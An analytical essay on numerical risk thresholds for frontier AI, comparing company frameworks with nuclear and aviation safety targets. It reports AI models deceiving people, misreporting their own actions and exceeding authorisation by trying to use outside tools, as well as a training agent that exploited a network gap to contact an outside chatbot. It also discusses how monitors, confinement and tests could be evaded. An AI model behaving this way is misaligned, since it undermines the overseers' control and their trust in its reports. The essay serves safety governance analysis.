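Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a version of the argument. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

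A promise to pause regardless of competitors is worth little if everyone expects the company to abandon it, but a company that does abandon it gives outsiders less reason to trust its next promise. A limit that binds all the companies at once would avoid this problem. Anthropic has promised to follow parts of its industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes shared standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. But a limit on capability wouldn't limit total risk, because companies could still release any number of models just below it.

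### What the frameworks contain

None of the main frameworks in force in December 2026 sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Each describes dangerous capabilities, and the company then judges whether its safeguards are good enough for a model that has them.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current in December, according to Anthropic (2026). One of its thresholds is an AI system that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Another is AI that could fully replace the company's own researchers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" for safety, for instance that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The policy includes several numbers describing capabilities, but none that defines "significantly".

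Anthropic also publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. This is close to an expected-value comparison, but made in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, calls the expected harm from known misalignment "low" and judges a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely". Anthropic may not be using these terms in a standard sense, but on the scale used by the UN's climate panel, "very unlikely" covers probabilities up to 10 per cent, 200 times the ceiling of 0.05 per cent per release.

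OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines High and Critical levels of capability. The company does not deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at the Critical level it must also do so during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations. OpenAI writes there that it estimates the severity and probability of harm and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. It relies on a "holistic judgment" of the evidence and does not put a number on "acceptable".

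The governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. This threshold does not distinguish disasters a society can recover from from those that would end it, which need a separate and much smaller risk budget. Anthropic comes closer to this distinction when it recommends that developers show their AI systems won't carry out sabotage that "irreversibly" raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

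The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and its internal governance bodies decide whether the argument is adequate.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign must define measurable tiers of risk, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. They must base the tiers on capabilities and may add estimates of risk. The code calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm, but lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

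| | Maximum probability | What decides | Total across releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Capability thresholds, then an argument for safety | One report covers several models, but with no running total |
| OpenAI | None | Capability tiers, then a judgement of remaining risk | None |
| Google DeepMind | None | Capability levels, then a safety case | None |
| EU code | None | Tiers that each company defines | None |

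Anthropic's practice of covering several models in one report partly addresses the problem of repeated releases, because it makes it harder to approve ten models separately and overlook their combined effect. But concluding every few months that the risk is low does not account for the total risk across reports. A company could show that total without changing anything else, by publishing its estimate for each period next to the sum of its earlier estimates.

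### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Jain said it showed what the company considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) reports that it had done worse on two important tests. It did not always describe its own actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised, including by trying to use outside tools.

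OpenAI stopped a successor to Astra because of how it behaved, not because it had reached a new capability level. Four weeks earlier, *Path to Astra* had announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the company's highest. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for release and went ahead with the model.

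OpenAI gave no probability of catastrophe for either model, so the figures here are invented. If the risk were 0.03 per cent for the earlier model and 0.08 per cent for GPT-6.1 Astra, both would pass a threshold of 1 per cent, but only the earlier model would pass a ceiling of 0.05 per cent. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra would leave more of the risk budget for later models.

The kind of safety standard OpenAI used also matters. If OpenAI requires only that each model be as safe as the one before, the risk per release stays constant and the total risk grows without limit. To keep the total finite, the standard has to rise with every release. The public statements don't show which kind OpenAI used, since the model both did worse on some tests and fell short of the company's standard.

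Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI confirmed its decision. One company's restraint therefore did not stop all new releases that day, although Sonnet 5.5 is a mid-range model and hardly a substitute for Astra. According to 吕, Anthropic acknowledged that no set of evaluations reliably catches every way a model can fail, so it also relies on outside evaluations and on safeguards that operate while the model is in use.

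### Risks before the release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use inside the company and release to the public. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review, and OpenAI may halt training or cancel a release if the evidence is insufficient. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 covers the document in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

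A laboratory's risk budget should cover training and internal use as well as releases, perhaps with a yearly limit. The OpenAI model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face in July was a research model that the company never planned to release. Models in internal use can reach the internet, the company's source code and its messages, so a laboratory could shelve every new model and still run most of the risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, argues for structured safety documentation before any advanced training run continues.

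OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, confining it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. If each layer fails one time in ten and the failures are independent, all four fail one time in 10,000. If there is also a one in 100 chance that a single cause defeats all of them, the total risk is about one in 100, almost all of it from that cause. A model that is good at deceiving people could be such a cause. OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, which a deceptive model might not do.

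An incident in September tested some of the layers. An agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the company stopped the work after about two and a half hours. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added two independent barriers. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but much of the delay in September came before anyone gave that order.

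Such protection costs money. In August, the technology reporter Ana Maria Constantin put the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A company can always ask whether another layer of protection is worth the price, and if it hasn't set a figure for the risk it accepts, it has no fixed point at which to stop cutting layers.

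### Targets for reactors and airliners

Other industries do set numerical benchmarks for risk. American nuclear regulators use one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 years. Engineers estimate these frequencies by listing the ways an accident could begin and multiplying the chances that each safety system then fails.

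For large airliners, any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be so improbable that it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This target came from a risk budget. Regulators began with a historical rate of about one serious accident per million hours, of which the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth. That gave a total of one in ten million for the systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each one a hundredth:

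1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The division works like the one across 20 releases, but it is across the parts of one aircraft instead of a sequence of models.

Even a limit of 1 per cent risk over 20 releases is lenient compared with these targets. It allows about 0.05 per cent per release, or 0.2 per cent a year for a laboratory that releases four models a year. That is 20 times the yearly benchmark for core damage in one reactor and 200 times the benchmark for a large early release of radioactive material, even though the loss from an AI catastrophe would be far greater.

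Both industries can also survive the failures they permit. If airlines flew 100 million hours a year, a rate of one in ten million per flight hour would allow ten accidents a year from systems failures. Such accidents kill people, but other aircraft keep flying, and investigators learn from the wreckage. A risk budget for the whole world cannot be averaged over a fleet, so copying the figure of one in a billion would not by itself make AI as safe as flying.

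The record can also correct the estimates. Cores melted in five commercial reactors at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, worse than the benchmark of one per 10,000, which not all of those plants had to meet. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways as their capabilities grow.

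### Risks too small to measure

The main practical objection to a numerical threshold is that nobody could check it. If a model has a probability p of failing in each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below some limit, that chance must be at most 5 per cent at the limit, which gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

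For a limit of 0.1 per cent, this is about 3,000 trials, as it was for the company's agents. For 0.05 per cent it is about 6,000, and for one company's share of a budget split among 12, it is more than 70,000. A laboratory with four releases a year would need about 750 years to reach 3,000. Fifty releases without a catastrophe only rule out a risk above about 6 per cent. The record of trials also cannot include a failure, because nobody would be left to record it.

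Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) accept much of this in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They distinguish risk thresholds, which are limits on how much risk is acceptable, from capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model too dangerous. Under a risk threshold, for example, a system might not be allowed to raise the probability of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled, since risk is what people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for now. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

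The frameworks of 2025 and 2026 follow the last part of that advice. They contain capability thresholds, but a reader can't tell what level of risk each threshold represents, or whether OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's represent the same level. A limit on how much one system may raise the probability of harm also needs a limit on the total increase from all systems, because twenty systems that each stay within the individual limit can together raise the probability by nearly 20 times that limit.

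Engineers can estimate the probability of a rare disaster without testing it directly by breaking the disaster into steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt something dangerous (one chance in 10), escape confinement (one in 50), avoid detection (one in 20) and do damage that nobody can repair (one in 10). Multiplying these gives one in 100,000. Showing that directly would take about 300,000 trials with no catastrophe, whereas the four steps would take only about 30, 150, 60 and 30 trials if each could be tested separately. But each step's probability has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. A monitor that catches 19 out of 20 clumsy attempts may catch far fewer by a model capable of escaping. The last step can't be tested safely, so its probability has to come from judgement.

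Near misses provide another kind of evidence. If experts think that one in 100 escapes from confinement would end in catastrophe, a ceiling of 0.05 per cent on the probability of catastrophe implies a ceiling of 5 per cent on the probability of an escape. Laboratories can observe escapes and survive them, as OpenAI did in July and September. Two escapes in one year could already suggest a rate above that limit, depending on how many models and training runs the company counts. The weak point is the estimate of one in 100, which might be much too low for more capable models.

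A simpler argument for less capable models is that they can't do the damage even if they try. Anthropic expects early arguments against sabotage to rely heavily on such limits. The argument gets weaker as models improve, as Astra's cybersecurity results show. Tests can also miss what a model can do. OpenAI treats the result of a single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on them, and Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

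What remains is judgement, and some people conclude that a made-up number is worse than none. But a company that releases a model has already decided that the risk is low enough, and writing down a range lets other people challenge it. It can also expose an error that words would hide. Suppose a laboratory is 90 per cent confident that a release carries a risk of only 0.01 per cent, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its safety case is badly wrong and the risk is 1 per cent. The average is

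0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% ≈ 0.11%

which is more than twice the ceiling of 0.05 per cent. To get below it, the laboratory must be at least 96 per cent sure of its safety case. Thousands more runs of the same test won't make it surer if what it doubts is the test.
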